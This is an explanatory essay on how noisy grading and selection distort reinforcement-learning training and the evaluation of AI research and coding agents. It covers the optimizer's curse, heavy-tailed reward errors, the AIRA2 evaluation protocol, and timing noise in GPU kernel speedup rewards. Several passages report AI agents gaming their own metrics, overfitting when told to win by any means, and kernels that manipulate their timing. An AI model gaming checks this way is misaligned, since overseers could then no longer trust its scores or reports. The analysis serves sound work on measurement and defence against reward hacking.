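In a simple example, a learner chooses between two options with the same average reward. One always gives a reward of 0.5, which the learner knows, and the other gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. The learner tries the variable option once and continues as long as its average so far is at least 0.5. Half of all learners get 0 on the first try and never return. The rest continue until their average falls below 0.5, which eventually happens to all of them by chance. Once every learner has stopped, their estimates of the variable option average 0.21, although its true average is 0.5.

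The effect should be milder in policy gradient, which does not keep an estimate for each option or abandon one after a single failure. The closest parallel in GRPO is the reverse of the opening example. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and the grader marks one wrong by chance. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven get +0.38 each. If it was the only rollout to use an unusual method, that method may not appear again for a long time.

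False passes do more harm on hard tasks, while false fails do more harm on easy ones.

Small steps and frequent returns to the same task favour the hot stove effect. A lucky wrong answer becomes more common, so it is graded more often and usually fails, while an unlucky correct answer becomes rarer and the policy has fewer chances to recover it. Large steps or a short run favour lucky passes, because the policy may drop the alternatives, or training may end, before later grading corrects the error. Repeatable grading errors also favour lucky passes, because a wrongly accepted answer passes every time it is sampled.

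Pass-or-fail scores weaken one part of Denrell and March's argument, because two options with the same average pass rate also have the same variance from one grade to the next. One can be noisier than the other only if scores take more than two values, such as the accuracy of a model that an agent has trained, or if errors arrive in clusters. For example, a solution that calls an outside service might pass every time on most days and fail every time during an outage. An outage early in training could then lead the agent to abandon a method that is as reliable on average as the alternatives.

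### Maximization bias in Q-learning

*Q-learning*, an older method of reinforcement learning, turns noise into overestimates more directly. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much future reward follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the method moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The maximum tends to select an action whose value the agent has overestimated. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. The update then passes this excess back to earlier states.

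Van Hasselt's remedy, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), is to keep two sets of estimates based on different experience. The algorithm chooses an action with one set and takes that action's value from the other. The luck that made the action look best in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the upward bias disappears. The method can instead underestimate the true maximum, because the chosen action may not be the best one. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver later found substantial overestimates in an agent that played Atari games, and showed that a version of this method reduced them and improved play.

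GRPO does not store action values or take a maximum over them, so this bias does not arise in its updates. The bias appears when someone compares several trained policies on noisy scores and keeps the one with the highest score. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

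## Choosing the best of many noisy scores

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an organization that picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. A training team makes the same kind of choice when it tests checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, and keeps the one with the highest score.

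### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. The estimate is unbiased if it equals $\mu_i$ on average over many repetitions. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate. The disappointment is $V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}$, the amount by which the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate.

A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) compares the winner with the option $b$ that is truly best:

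$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the second because no estimate is higher than the winner's. The right-hand side averages to zero because $b$ does not depend on the estimates. The average disappointment therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever noise can change the winner.

In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. A decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0, although no other option would have been better. This disappointment grows to 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.5 with ten, the same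 figure as in the Q-learning example.

Errors that the options share inflate the winner's estimate less. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner usually looks better than it is. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is correct on average.

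### Twenty equal checkpoints

Suppose a team tests 20 checkpoints on 100 tasks each, and every checkpoint has a true solve rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the top checkpoint scores about 59% on average. If the team reports that score, it overstates the checkpoint's true solve rate by about 9 points.

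Teams usually test all checkpoints on the same tasks, so the scores share some of their error. An easy set of tasks raises every score without affecting which checkpoint wins. If half the variance of each score is shared, the average inflation falls from 9.3 points to 6.6.

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Choosing the best of 100 equally good checkpoints would inflate the winner's score by about 12.5 points, only a third more than choosing the best of 20.

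### Inflated scores and wrong choices

When the options differ in value, selection can fail in two ways. The winner's score may be too high, and the winner may not be the best option. Smith and Winkler examined three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with errors of standard deviation 1. Their original figures for the disappointment were wrong, and they published a *Correction* in 2007 after a reader alerted them:

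| $\Delta$ | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment still shrinks as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the paper had claimed. Smith and Winkler attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation model. The old figures closely match the winning estimate minus the value of the *best* option, rather than the value of the option chosen. At $\Delta = 1$, the winning estimate averages 1.22 and the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average, so the disappointment is 0.54. Of that, 0.22 is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the best option's value of 1, and 0.32 is the value lost by sometimes choosing the wrong option.

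The same split applies to checkpoints. Suppose that the true accuracies of the 20 checkpoints vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of them then averages 55.6%. How close the team gets to it depends on the number of tasks:

| Tasks per checkpoint | Winner's average score | Winner's average true accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.9% | 52.9% | 8.0 points |
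| 400 | 57.3% | 54.3% | 3.0 points |
| 1,600 | 56.1% | 55.2% | 0.9 points |

These figures hold if the errors are independent and normally distributed. With 100 tasks, selection is still worth doing, since the winner is 2.9 points better than a checkpoint picked at random. That is about half the gain a perfect test would have given, and the team believes the gain is almost four times as large as it is.

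### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler recommend treating an estimate as one piece of evidence and combining it with what the decision maker believed beforehand. If true values are spread around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the revised estimate is

$$\hat\mu_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i - m)$$

The fraction is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a noisy one, so noisy estimates move further towards the mean. For the checkpoints tested on 100 tasks, the fraction is $9/(9+25) = 0.26$. A winning score of 60.9% therefore shrinks to 52.9%, which is the winner's true accuracy on average.

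The correction works because the revised estimate already accounts for all the scores, including which one is highest, so choosing the highest-scoring option reveals nothing more about it. But this depends on a suitable prior, the distribution of true values that the decision maker assumes before seeing the scores. Ben-Haim asks where such a distribution is supposed to come from.

The variance of the true accuracies can be estimated from many similar choices. If the checkpoint scores have a variance of 34 and sampling error accounts for 25 of that, the true accuracies have a variance of about 9. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this approach to experiments at Meta. Its model estimates how strongly to correct results in general and adjusts the correction for each experiment, so that one unusual result need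 not be treated like the rest. The paper reports less bias and more reliable error ranges than with existing methods, even when the data departed substantially from the model's assumptions.

When all the scores are equally noisy and share a prior, the correction moves each one towards the same mean by the same fraction, so it changes neither the ranking nor any decision based on it. The correction can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others.

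### When some scores are noisier than others

Suppose policy A truly solves 60% of tasks and policy B solves 58%. A is tested on about 600 tasks, which gives its score a standard error of about 2 points. B is tested on only about 38, which gives its score a standard error of about 8 points. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of about 8.2 points, so B outscores A about 40% of the time. If both scores had a standard error of 2 points, B would outscore A only about 24% of the time.

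More candidates make the problem much worse. If the team compares A with ten policies like B, at least one of the ten outscores A about 99% of the time. The highest score among the ten averages 70%, so the team would adopt an inferior policy and expect it to be 10 points better than A.

The Bayesian correction can reverse the choice when some scores are noisier than others. If true accuracies average 55% with a standard deviation of 4 points, a score of 60% with a standard error of 2 points is corrected to 59%, while a score of 70% with a standard error of 8 points is corrected to 58%.

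A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labeled correctly. The other nine held 45 coins each, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Five of those labels were above 50, and the highest was 60.

An extreme score can therefore be a sign that the measurement is unreliable. Denrell and Liu (2012) made this argument about people and firms in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. If luck affects some performers' results more than others', the very highest results come mostly from the performers it affects more. Performers just below the top can then be better on average than those at the top.

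For example, suppose that true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The scoring error has a standard deviation of 2 for half of the candidates and 15 for the other half. Candidates who score 60 have an average true quality of about 54, because 39% of them come from the precisely measured group. Candidates who score 70 average only about 52, because more than 99% of them come from the noisy group. A rule that always takes the highest score would select a candidate who scored 70 over one who scored 60.

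In training, some scores can be noisier than others for many reasons. One solution may call an outside service while another does not, or an agent may validate one model on far fewer examples than another. If a team does not record how noisy each score is, it cannot apply the correction.

### Errors with heavy tails

Even when every candidate has the same error distribution, the shape of that distribution affects how strongly a high score indicates high quality. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability that an error exceeds $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, so very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines strong selection on a score $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is an independent error.

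They proved that when only candidates scoring above a threshold are kept, the effect of raising the threshold depends on how the error and true quality are distributed. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the average true quality of the kept candidates without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality has a much lighter tail, that average eventually falls back to the average of all candidates.

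Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and candidates must score above 20 to pass. If the error has the same distribution, quality and error contribute equally, so the candidates that pass have an average true quality of about 10. If instead the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for large $x$, an error above 20 happens once in 400 cases, while the probability of a true quality above 10 is still less than 1 in $10^{23}$. Almost every candidate that passes then does so because of its error, and the average true quality of those that pass is only about 0.1.

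A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence, the quantity being penalized. The policy produces a rollout with an enormous score just often enough to raise the average. Suppose the reference model's score exceeds 1,000 with a probability of one in a million, as under the $1/x^2$ rule. Scores above 1,000 then average 2,000, so raising that probability to one in a thousand, while keeping the relative odds of those scores the same, adds about 2 to the average score. The resulting KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the chance of exceeding $x$ were $e^{-x}$, raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to one in a thousand would add only about 1 to the average and produce a KL divergence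 of about 0.99.

These results describe what the objective permits. Kwa and colleagues point out that such policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may well find others whose true quality improves. Their favourable results for light-tailed errors also assume that error and quality are independent, which they say seems false in practice.

To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, they used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while greatly increasing KL divergence. They take this as evidence that the models they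 tested have light-tailed errors, but warn that future sources of reward could differ.

The extreme result cannot occur when rewards are bounded, as in pass-or-fail grading. It matters more for scores without a natural upper limit, such as a measured speed-up, where a lucky timing can produce a very large score.

### What AIRA2 found about research agents

Selection has a particularly strong effect on agents that do machine learning research. Such an agent writes programs that train models, measures each model's accuracy on validation data held back from training, and then modifies the most promising program. Because the agent selects on noisy scores in each round, a lucky program can become the starting point for many later ones.

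Earlier agents of this kind chose their final submissions poorly. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predecessor system would have raised the share of its runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points if it had chosen by test score instead of validation score. Its results also got worse when it searched for longer. Researchers had attributed this to overfitting, in which the agent adapts to peculiarities of its validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noisy evaluation instead.

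AIRA2 was tested on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. Eight agents worked in parallel for up to 72 hours, with three runs per competition. The main measure was percentile rank, the agent's position on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place.

Without the new protocol, agents reported their own validation scores and could divide the data however they liked. The protocol, called Hidden Consistent Evaluation, made four changes:

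- It split the labelled data once, at random, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate in every run used the same split.
- It hid the labels of the last two parts from the agents.
- A separate program computed all the scores, so agents no longer reported their own.
- It chose the final submission on data that had played no part in the search.

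| Percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The text of the paper gives smaller gains than the table, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, and does not explain the difference. The standard errors of the individual ranks are between 3.4 and 4.3 points, so the difference between two ranks has a standard error of about 5.5 points. All the gains, in both the text and the table, are more than twice that. The fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is too small relative to this error to count as a decline. The table shows that agents without the protocol stopped improving after the first day, which is a weaker result than the paper's claim that their performance degraded.

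Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier "overfitting" came from evaluation noise, not from memorizing the data. Their best evidence comes from using the protocol and choosing the final submission in two ways, once by its score on the data that had guided the search and once by its score on untouched data. If the agent had been overfitting the search data, the first method should have done clearly worse than the second as the search went on. The two methods gave nearly the same results, and test performance kept rising under both. The researchers add that real overfitting may still appear when agents search for longer.

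That comparison makes memorization an unlikely explanation for the results under the protocol. It does not establish that noise explains the results without it, because the protocol changed several things at once. It removed the chance error that comes from comparing candidates on different splits. It also stopped agents from gaming their own metrics and from reporting scores computed by faulty code, which are not chance errors in the same sense. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug that gave a perfect validation score whatever the data, which ended all further progress in that run. Averaging over many splits would not have helped, because the bug would have given a perfect score on each one.

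To separate these causes, someone would have to run agents that report their own scores on a fixed split, and agents that use changing splits but are scored by a separate program. The paper's experiments isolate only the fourth change, which made little difference.

The fixed split is consistent with Smith and Winkler's point about shared errors. If all candidates are scored on the same examples, an easy sample raises every score equally and doesn't affect which candidate wins. But when each candidate is scored on its own split, some can get easier samples than others, and a longer search is more likely to find one with a lucky score.

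### Selection gaps in other research agents

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?*, measured how much such agents lose when they choose their own submissions. They compared the submission with the best validation score to the one with the best hidden test score, the "oracle" choice. When the system made many independent attempts and kept the best, its choice fell 6.8 percentile points short of the oracle. The gap was only 1.9 points for a single agent in one 24-hour session. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this gap is smaller because the agent uses the same validation procedure throughout, which makes its scores comparable.

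Their results for parallel agents show that extra candidates can be hard to use. On 14 competitions, running three independent agents instead of one raised the oracle result from 69.3 to 71.8, but raised the result of the system's own choice only from 66.5 to 67.8. Letting the three agents message each other lowered the result of the system's own choice to 58.9, but the oracle result only to 68.6. With so few competitions, the confidence intervals for one agent and three independent agents overlap heavily.

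The oracle choice is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because it takes the highest of many noisy test scores. If the 20 equal checkpoints from the earlier example were tested on 100 hidden tasks, the oracle's choice would score 59% and an ordinary choice would average 50%, a gap of 9 points even though no checkpoint was better than the others. Part of any such gap is therefore inflation of the oracle's score, and only the rest is true quality that a better selection method could recover. This applies to the gap of about 4 points that remained in AIRA2 and to the 9 to 13 points in the earlier system.

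Another study supports AIRA2's claim that memorization is not the main problem. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models for eight datasets while repeatedly consulting the same validation set. In one experiment, a second agent had to reproduce the result from the training data and a prompt of at most 32 tokens. It largely succeeded, so the winning strategy could not have depended on many details of the validation examples.

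In a second experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. These one-bit answers worked at least as well as full scores. They also limit how much an agent can overfit, because 50 queries allow only about 14 million possible records of when the first seven improvements occurred. Bertran and colleagues can therefore bound the error for every model that such a record could lead to. On 5,000 validation examples, with 95% confidence over the whole sequence, the reported accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy for the first model and within 4.7 points for the seventh improvement.

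Overfitting did appear when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. This advantage disappeared when another agent worked from the short prompt.

All the validation sets in this study had at least 5,000 examples or, for the text dataset, millions of tokens. At 50% accuracy, 5,000 examples give a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 5 points for 100 tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that reusing a large validation set does little harm, but it doesn't test how much harm noise does when the set is small.

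### Resampling until a test passes

A pass-or-fail grader often leaves no single highest score to choose, so a system can instead generate solutions until one passes and submit that one. Some teams also collect training data this way. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false positives limit the method's accuracy however many attempts the system makes. On any one task, the chance that the submitted solution is correct equals the share of passes that are correct, which the previous section calculated. More attempts raise the chance that something passes but do not change that share. False negatives matter less, because the system can try again.

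They tested this on MBPP and a similar set of exercises, HumanEval. They ran solutions on the original tests, then used much larger test suites to check whether the ones that passed were correct. Passing solutions from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited resampling, some of these models were less accurate than a single attempt by the stronger model GPT-4o.

Across a set of tasks, passes on later attempts are the least likely to be correct. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, with true pass rates of 80% and 2%, and that the grader passes 5% of wrong solutions and fails 10% of correct ones. Of the passes on the first attempt, 93% are correct. By the fifth attempt, nearly all the easy tasks already have a passing solution, so only 32% of new passes are correct. If a wrong submission loses as much as a correct one gains, the system should stop after three attempts,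 even if further attempts take no time or compute.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern. They drew 200 solutions per task and varied the penalty for submitting a wrong one. When wrong submissions carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. Wrong solutions that passed also followed the requested naming and formatting rules less closely than correct ones.

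Audits of graders may find more false negatives than false positives. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of a new set of coding tasks that found 28 grader defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. One of those two came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of cases. Because 12 correct circuit designs out of 13 were enough, a submission with a proven fault passed. These counts don't show how often each kind of error occurs, and a single false positive that a system can trigger repeatedly may matter more than many false negatives.

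The error rates can also change with the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models produce wrong solutions that pass fixed checks more often. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, but their result may describe the share of passing solutions that are wrong, rather than the share of wrong solutions that pass. Suppose a weak model is correct 30% of the time and 5% of its wrong solutions pass, while a strong one is correct 80% of the time and 15% of its wrong solutions pass. If all correct solutions pass, about 10% of the weak model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with about 4% of the strong model's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring the grader's error rates again whenever the model changes, and a policy in training changes with every update. It also warns that adding language model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted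 if the judges share blind spots.

### What held-out data can repair

The simplest protection against an inflated score is to test the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. If a team has 20 checkpoints that each have a true success rate of 50%, and it retests the top scorer on 100 fresh tasks, the new score will average 50% because the new tasks don't repeat the luck of the first test. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning similarly uses one estimate to choose an action and another to value it. The retest removes the bias only if the team reports the new score alone. If it retests the top five and reports the highest result, selection inflates the score again.

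Retesting the selected checkpoint corrects its score but doesn't change which checkpoint was selected. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) makes the general point that statistical corrections can give a valid estimate for the selected policy but can't find a better one if that policy is ineffective. Finding a better checkpoint takes more measurement before the selection, ideally concentrated on the few candidates that might be best.

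Held-out data also has to give unbiased scores. For *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), Bastani and colleagues also searched a decade of one management journal and found 55 papers that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two estimated those gains with a predictive model instead of measuring them directly. The researchers then simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, built so that no policy could beat random assignment. The usual method still gave estimated gains of about 60%. They also prove that choosing and evaluating a policy on separate data does not prevent such errors if the predictive model is biased, because the policy can benefit from a bias that both datasets share. A plain average of outcomes for each option on a fixed list does not have this problem.

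A checkpoint's score on held-out tasks is an average of the grader's verdicts, which can be wrong. Suppose two checkpoints each solve 60% of tasks, one with fast code and the other with slow code. As in the earlier example, a crowded machine wrongly fails 1% of the fast solutions and 20% of the slow ones. The first checkpoint then scores 59.4% and the second 48.0%. This 11.4-point gap will persist on fresh tasks graded on the same machine.

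## Time limits and speed rewards

In the earlier examples, the crowded machine wrongly failed 20% of slow solutions and 1% of fast ones. A time limit alone can produce rates like these. Most test suites stop any program that runs too long, if only to catch programs that never finish, and a program's running time varies from run to run.

### How load blurs a time limit

On an idle machine, a 10-second limit is a sharp rule that passes a 9-second program and fails an 11-second one. On a shared machine, other jobs compete for the processor, memory and disk. Suppose that each run takes the program's usual time $m$ multiplied by a random slowdown, and that the logarithm of the slowdown is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$ (a *lognormal* slowdown with spread $\sigma$). With a time limit $L$, the program then fails with probability

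$$P(\text{fail}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(L/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose two correct programs usually take 4 and 9 seconds, the time limit is 10 seconds, and run times have a spread of 0.2. The slower program fails when a run takes more than 11% longer than usual, which happens about 30% of the time. The faster one fails only when a run takes more than two and a half times as long as usual, which happens about twice in a million runs.

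| Usual time | Failure rate, spread 0.1 | Failure rate, spread 0.2 | Failure rate, spread 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 6 s | 0% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 8 s | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 9 s | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| 11 s | 83% | 68% | 59% |

The noise works in both directions. At a spread of 0.2, an 11-second program that should fail passes 32% of the time.

The problem gets worse with more tests. If ten tests each take 9 seconds and the load varies independently between them, a correct program passes all ten only 3% of the time.

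Subtracting the group's mean score in GRPO does not remove the effect of a slowdown shared by the whole group. Suppose a group has four slower and four faster programs, and the load slows all eight by the same factor. In 30% of such groups, the four slower programs fail and get an advantage of −1 each, while the four faster ones get +1. In the other 70%, all eight pass and the policy does not change. Training therefore shifts the policy towards the faster programs, although all eight are correct.

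Rerunning failed programs helps only somewhat. If the grader accepts a program that passes at least one of three independent runs, the failure rate of the 9-second program drops from 30% to 3%, but the 11-second program passes 68% of the time. If the machine stays busy throughout, the reruns are not independent and help less. Raising the limit to 20 seconds works better, because the 9-second program then fails only about once in 30,000 runs, but programs that hang occupy the grader for twice as long, and some programs that the designer meant to exclude will pass.

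### When a preference for speed is wanted

Speed is sometimes part of the true reward. A programming contest may set its time limit so that a program comparing every pair of items fails on large inputs, while one that sorts the items first passes. A company that runs the same code millions of times a day has good reason to want it fast. Even then, a time limit is a crude way to reward speed. In the table's middle column, cutting the usual time from 9 seconds to 8 raises the pass rate by 17 points, while cutting it from 6 to 4 adds half a point.

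Often, though, the limit exists only to stop programs that hang, and a preference for speed can then worsen programs in ways the tests don't measure. Validating input takes time, so if no test contains malformed input, validation can only lower a program's score. The same applies to exact arithmetic when the tests tolerate rounding errors. If the limit covers the agent's whole attempt, running the full test suite before submitting uses time that a less thorough agent saves. Code can also become less clear, because a plain loop is often easier to review than a hand-tuned one.

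An incorrect program that usually passes the tests can score higher than a correct but slow one, as with the subtle bug in the earlier example.

### Do resource limits change what succeeds?

The best evidence comes from tests of finished models and concerns memory and processor limits more than time. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under the six resource settings described earlier. Between three times the stated resources and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 percentage points and the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to the resource-intensive methods described earlier, and concludes that tight limits unintentionally reward very efficient strategies, while generous ones favour agents that can use everything available.

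The effect had the same direction in the other Anthropic models tested, but its size varied. It was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic tried each of 227 problems ten times and raised the available memory up to five times the baseline. Scores rose with each increase, but the total gain was 1.54 points. With about 2,270 attempts per setting, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so chance could explain much of that gain.

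Anthropic mentions time limits only in passing. It says that they begin to matter in some configurations, and that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it did not measure this. If slow responses are the cause, a fixed time limit would hurt attempts with many steps the most.

A time limit that is loose enough may do no harm, which is probably why cutting the processor allowance made no clear difference in Ding and colleagues' regrading.

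Anthropic therefore recommends giving each task a guaranteed allocation and a higher threshold at which the system stops it, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0. Its developers ran the tasks with a large surplus of time, memory and processor power, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. But the new version also repaired some tasks and dropped others that had become too easy, so calibration may not explain the whole improvement.

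None of these measurements tracked a policy during training. Limits don't change how a finished model behaves, but a policy in training is rewarded for using methods that stay within them. Tight limits should therefore affect training more than evaluation, but this is still a prediction.

### Why a ratio of times rewards variance

Some training systems reward speed directly. Most of them write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), often in Nvidia's CUDA language. The usual reward for a correct kernel is its measured speedup, the running time of a reference program divided by the kernel's own:

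$$r = \frac{t_{\text{ref}}}{t}$$

This formula favours programs whose running time varies. Suppose the reference and program A always take 10 seconds, while program B takes 5 seconds on half its runs and 15 on the other half. A and B both average 10 seconds. A's speedup is always 1, but B's is 2 on a fast run and 0.67 on a slow one, for an average of 1.33. If B instead took 6 or 18 seconds, it would be 20% slower than A on average, but its mean speedup would still be 1.11.

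The reason is that $1/t$ is a convex function, so a fast run raises it by more than an equally slow run lowers it. Whenever $t$ varies,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{t}\right] > \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

For lognormal running times, the left side is $e^{\sigma^2}$ times the right, so it is 4% larger when $\sigma = 0.2$ and 28% larger when $\sigma = 0.5$.

If every program in a group has the same spread, the ratio inflates all their rewards by the same factor, and GRPO removes that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The bias matters when some programs vary more than others, for example because they depend on memory that other jobs are using. Like the grader's bias against slow solutions, this bias does not shrink with more measurements.

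### One lucky timing in a group

A ratio also has no upper limit, so a single bad measurement can dominate an update. Suppose two of eight correct kernels are 1.5 times as fast as the reference and the other six are no faster. With accurate timing, GRPO gives each of the two faster kernels an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six −0.58.

Now suppose one of the six ordinary kernels appears to run ten times as fast as the reference program, perhaps because the reference stalled during the comparison. The group's mean rises from 1.13 to 2.25. The lucky kernel gets an advantage of +2.64, and the two genuine improvements get −0.26 each, so training now makes them less likely.

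### How CUDA-L1 timed its programs

The most detailed published account of timing noise in this kind of training comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*. They trained a model on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each ask for a faster version of a program written with the machine-learning library PyTorch. Timings of identical code varied significantly on their A100 GPUs, and they describe this noise as particularly harmful to the stability of training. They measured each program as follows:

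1. Give each evaluation its own GPU. Sharing one made timings much more variable, even when the GPU did not appear busy.
2. Run both the reference and the new program in every round, in random order, because whichever runs second tends to benefit from a warmed-up GPU.
3. Repeat this for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million rounds.
4. Divide the speedups from all rounds into seven buckets, average each bucket, and discard the evaluation if the variance between the averages exceeds 0.005.
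5. Take the median of the seven averages.
6. Cut the result to two decimal places, rounding towards 1, so that 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
7. If the speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, measure it again on another GPU of the same type. Accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10%.

The last step was necessary because large false speedups occasionally appeared despite the other precautions. Li and colleagues blame "GPU turbulence" but do not explain the term or say how often it occurred. A disturbance lasting the whole half hour could produce such speedups by shifting all seven averages together. The variance check would then pass, the median would be as inflated as the mean, and a million rounds would be no more accurate than a thousand. A second GPU is a more independent check, for the same reason that rerunning slow code on an idle machine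 could expose false failures.

Most results never received that check. Half of the final programs had speedups of 1.42 or less, so a kernel falsely measured at 1.3 could easily have entered training without a second measurement. The variance limit is also stricter, in relative terms, for faster programs. It allows a standard deviation of about 0.07 between the bucket averages, which is 7% of a speedup of 1 but only 0.7% of a speedup of 10. If timing noise is proportional to the speedup, the rule discards evaluations of very fast programs more often.

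The protocol doesn't remove the ratio's bias toward variance either, because each bucket is an average of ratios. This bias is probably small on a dedicated GPU. A spread of 5% would add about 0.25% to the speedup.

Under this protocol, timing each program takes 30 minutes, so a group of eight takes four GPU-hours. Li and colleagues compared several training methods and several ways of choosing examples for the prompt, but they did not compare this protocol with one that used less compute, so their results do not show how much of the measurement was needed.

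A program's measured time can be too short by chance, which is a lucky timing, or because the code manipulates the timing, as 82 of the 250 programs did in CUDA-L1's initial implementation.

In the final results, the average speedup was 3.12, well above both the median of 1.42 and the 75th percentile of 2.25. A few very large values raised the average, including one speedup of 120 that added almost 0.5 by itself. Because speedup is a ratio, a few tasks can dominate a benchmark average even when every measurement is correct, just as one lucky timing can dominate a group.

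### Milestones against raw speedup

A designer can also limit how much any speedup is worth. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, tested this by training a 230-billion-parameter model from ByteDance with two different rewards. The first was the raw speedup over torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimizer, with −1 for an incorrect kernel. The second gave points for reaching milestones:

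- −1 if the kernel was incorrect
- 1 if it was correct but missed both speed targets
- 2 if it took at least 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch code
- 3 if it also beat torch.compile by that margin

They evaluated both models on KernelBench, whose tasks they had kept out of the training data:

| Result | Raw speedup | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct kernels | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than ordinary PyTorch | 90.4% | 98.4% |
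| Faster than torch.compile | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Average speedup over ordinary PyTorch | 1.70 | 2.60 |
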